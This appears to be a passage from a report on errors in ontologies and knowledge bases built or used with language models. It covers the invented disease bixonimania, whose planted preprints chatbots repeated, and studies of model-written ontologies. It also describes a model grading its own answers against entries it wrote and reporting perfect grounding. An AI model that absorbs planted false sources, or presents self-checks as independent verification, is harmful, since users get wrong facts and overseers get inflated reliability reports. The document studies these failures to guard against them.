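Some entries are right when written and become wrong later. Others are wrong because two groups use a term differently. Suppose the pump's maker uses "maximum temperature" for what the seal can withstand, while the plant's operators use it for the temperature that sets off an alarm. If a program merges their tables, both figures end up in one column. Hannah, de Berardinis and colleagues (2025), in *RELRaE*, found a similar fault in AnIML, a published format for laboratory data whose schema defines some concepts several times, with inconsistent explanations.

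Missing exceptions are harder to find, because the entry is true in most cases. According to one rule in Srinivasan and Menzies' study, more changes to a software project's requirements are likely to raise its cost and leave teams idle. One expert objected that this does not apply to small changes that are easy to adopt. A second expert, with 30 years' experience, accepted the rule as it stood, so a review by that expert alone would have missed the exception.

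An error in a structured source also spreads to the conclusions derived from it. If the ontology contains a wrong limit for EPDM and the plant has 40 pumps with EPDM seals, a reasoner will derive 40 wrong limits, but correcting that one entry corrects all 40.

### Bixonimania

A false source can pass through all of these steps if nobody reads it closely. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students how language models acquire information. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which publishes research before peer review. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens.

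The papers contained obvious clues. Osmanovic Thunström lists several in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. One paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the university does not exist, and the acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

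Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers came from prompts that named the disease, which encourages a model to accept that it exists. But Osmanovic Thunström also got a chatbot to suggest bixonimania by describing symptoms. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time at a screen.

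She attributes the result mainly to training data. But Copilot gave its answer only weeks after the first blog post, which is very little time to train and release a model, so it probably found the material through a web search. If so, the failure came from retrieval, and an assistant that searches a company's documents could fail the same way.

In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) cited one of the preprints about the invented disease in a peer-reviewed journal. The journal withdrew the article 16 months later. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editor attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The article's authors disagreed with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more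 credible, but neither magazine reports a comparison of the chatbots' answers before and after the citation appeared.

A common rule is to accept a fact only if several sources support it. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted "three different places, three different sources". The fake disease bixonimania would have passed this test because it appeared on a blog, on a preprint server and in a journal, although all three led back to one team. A knowledge base should therefore record where each source got its information and count sources that depend on each other as one. Maintainers can also use this record to find and remove every entry that relied on a withdrawn source.

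Converting the papers to a knowledge graph could have made the deception harder to detect. An extraction program might store "bixonimania is caused by blue light" and leave out the statement that the paper was invented.

### Models as authors of ontologies

Because experts are slow and expensive, developers increasingly have models write part of the ontology. Hannah and colleagues, some of whom work at Unilever, tested this on AnIML. Its schema shows which items belong together but often not how they are related. Their system names these relations in four steps:

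1. A program finds pairs of connected concepts.
2. Fixed rules give each relation a simple label. For "argon" and "noble gases", the rule produces "has noble gases".
3. GPT-4o keeps the label or improves it, in this case to "member of".
4. A model from another company, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates the label on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes". If the rating is below "likely", the system goes back to the label from step 2.

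Three experts wrote reference labels. The table shows the share of labels whose embeddings were very similar (at least 0.85) or loosely similar (at least 0.6) to those of the experts' labels.

| Method | Very similar | At least loosely similar |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 49.3% | 86.3% |
| Model only | 38.8% | 90.6% |
| Rules, then model | 57.6% | 96.4% |

The combination did best, and the model alone produced fewer close matches than the simple rules. Hannah and colleagues acknowledge that labels with similar wording can still describe different relations, so the loose figure probably overstates how many labels were right.

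The automatic judge was less convincing. A separate expert agreed with it 41.7% of the time at the threshold the system uses, which counts only "likely" and "yes" as acceptance. Agreement rose to 93.3% when "possible" also counted, but the judge then filtered out very little, accepting between 88% and 95% of each method's labels.

A knowledge base that a model writes from memory can look well organized even when most of its entries don't match the source. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to reproduce 30 headings from the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus*. The model's version was divided into clusters about as clearly as the original, but 94.3% of its entries were not in the corresponding part of the book. Many may have been reasonable modern synonyms, which would make them unfaithful to Roget but not false. In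 his most striking example, the model replaced words for "right-handed", such as "dextral", with "hazel" and "chestnut". But *Roget's* has a separate heading for brown, so this comparison may have mixed up two headings.

His other two tests involve facts. For about 1,500 philosophers, only 9% of the influences the model named matched Wikidata, compared with 59% of the citizenships. The paper also gives hallucination rates above 93% for every field, but these cannot be shares of all the model's answers if 59% of the citizenships were right. For 50 papers on COVID-19, the model listed 53 references, compared with 654 in the database, and gave none for 36 of the papers. Nearly all the document identifiers it supplied were wrong. Boudourides warns that such errors could become permanent if libraries add them to their catalogues, and proposes first comparing model-written records with a trusted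 graph. That works for the parts of a subject that a trusted graph already covers, but those parts have the least need for a new graph.

Modern systems usually give the model documents or data to work from, which should help. The results can still vary widely, as they did for the three ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the same UniProt material.

Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, examined the internal states of two small Qwen3 models to find out how they classify things. They copied part of the model's internal state for Australia, a country, into its processing of Amsterdam, a city. If the model stores the class separately from other facts, it should call Amsterdam a country but still place it in the Netherlands. With one of the best methods, the class changed as intended in about 58% of cases, and the other facts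 stayed the same in about 76%. "Material" was among the classes that were harder to change cleanly.

A model may therefore correctly classify EPDM as a synthetic rubber without having a separate record of that class that it applies consistently elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues point out that their methods may be too imprecise to isolate such a record. The experiment also used only questions the models had already answered correctly, so it does not measure how often models make errors when they write ontologies.

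### When the same model writes, answers and judges

Suppose a model writes in the plant's knowledge base that EPDM is a natural rubber, when it is synthetic. When an engineer asks about EPDM, the model retrieves this entry and repeats the error. The same model then checks the answer against the knowledge base, finds the entry and marks the claim as supported. The assistant scores 100% for grounding, even though the claim and the evidence for it both came from the model.

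An invented example shows how much a reviewer's independence can matter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 entries and 100 are wrong. A reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's catches 80 and leaves 20. If the model reviews its own work, it may repeat its mistakes on 70 of the wrong entries. Even if it catches 80% of the other 30, 76 errors remain. If the judge checks only against the knowledge base itself, all 100 remain and the measured error rate is zero.

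Using a judge from another company, as Hannah and colleagues did, reduces the problem but may not remove it, because models from different companies learn from and search much of the same material. For example, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all treated bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. An independent check needs evidence that did not come from a model, such as a manufacturer's data sheet, a measurement or an expert's judgement.

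### What human review added

Srinivasan and Menzies had such evidence, because they judged each method by how well the software had performed in recorded tests. Each method had to find good settings for systems such as the PostgreSQL database after trying only 24 combinations. In most of the methods, GPT-OSS-120B saw the results of four combinations and proposed four more, and an ordinary search program chose the other 16. The table shows how often each method was in the statistically best group. Srinivasan and Menzies tested human review on eight of the 49 datasets.

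| Method | All 49 datasets | Eight with expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no added knowledge | 36 | 6 |
| Model lists rules first | 36 | 5 |
| Model lists rules, then checks each proposal against them | 44 | 5 |
| Model reads documentation | 33 | 4 |
| Model uses rules reviewed by an expert | Not tested | 7 |
| Search program alone (EZR) | 34 | 7 |

The experts accepted 47 of the model's 61 proposed rules, amended eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. The rejected rule was to leave one of PostgreSQL's protections against data corruption on after turning another off. The expert who rejected it said this makes no sense if the aim is to limit the damage.

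The reviewed rules brought a modest gain. With them, the model's typical result was better than with no added knowledge on seven datasets and equal on the eighth. It was also better than EZR's on seven and equal on one. But EZR was in the best group just as often, at no cost and without a language model. The experiment did not test the 61 rules without review, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the experts' corrections and how much from having the rules at all. The experts also answered follow-up questions, some based on extra test results that did not count towards the limit of 24.

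Srinivasan and Menzies conclude that domain knowledge helps only when it is checked, but they use "checked" in two senses. The experts checked whether the rules were true. In the method that did best on the 49 datasets, the model checked only whether its proposals obeyed its own rules, so a false rule would have survived. That check helps when a model states a rule and then breaks it, but it cannot replace a review of the knowledge base.

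### Do people trust a wrong answer more when it looks grounded?

Experiments with the general public suggest that citations raise trust in AI answers even when they don't support those answers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links increased trust, and invented links did so as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, similarly found that even random citations raised trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

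Many users will not check. Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* treated sources as proof, but complained that checking them takes a lot of effort. The form of the evidence can make checking easier or harder. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. Each participant saw the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by a model.

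People who saw the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those who had the full article, and worked faster. Those who saw the explanation were also fast, but noticed fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, so an explanation from a more neutral prompt might do less harm. But an assistant that explains its own mistaken answer is doing much the same thing, justifying a wrong answer.

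A visible warning is not a simple fix either. Li and Aral found that highlighting how confident the AI was lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. In another experiment, reported in *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that some participants ignored explanations when they felt sure they knew the topic.

None of these experiments tested engineers, or a label such as "consistent with the ontology". Engineers may be more careful with a figure they will have to sign for, but they might also trust a formal-sounding label more than a web link. The results from Irons and colleagues support showing the original evidence rather than a model's account of it. For P-101, the assistant would show the row from the table, with its source and the date it was last checked. If the seal has been replaced since then, the engineer has a reason to doubt the limit, even though the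 assistant copied it correctly.
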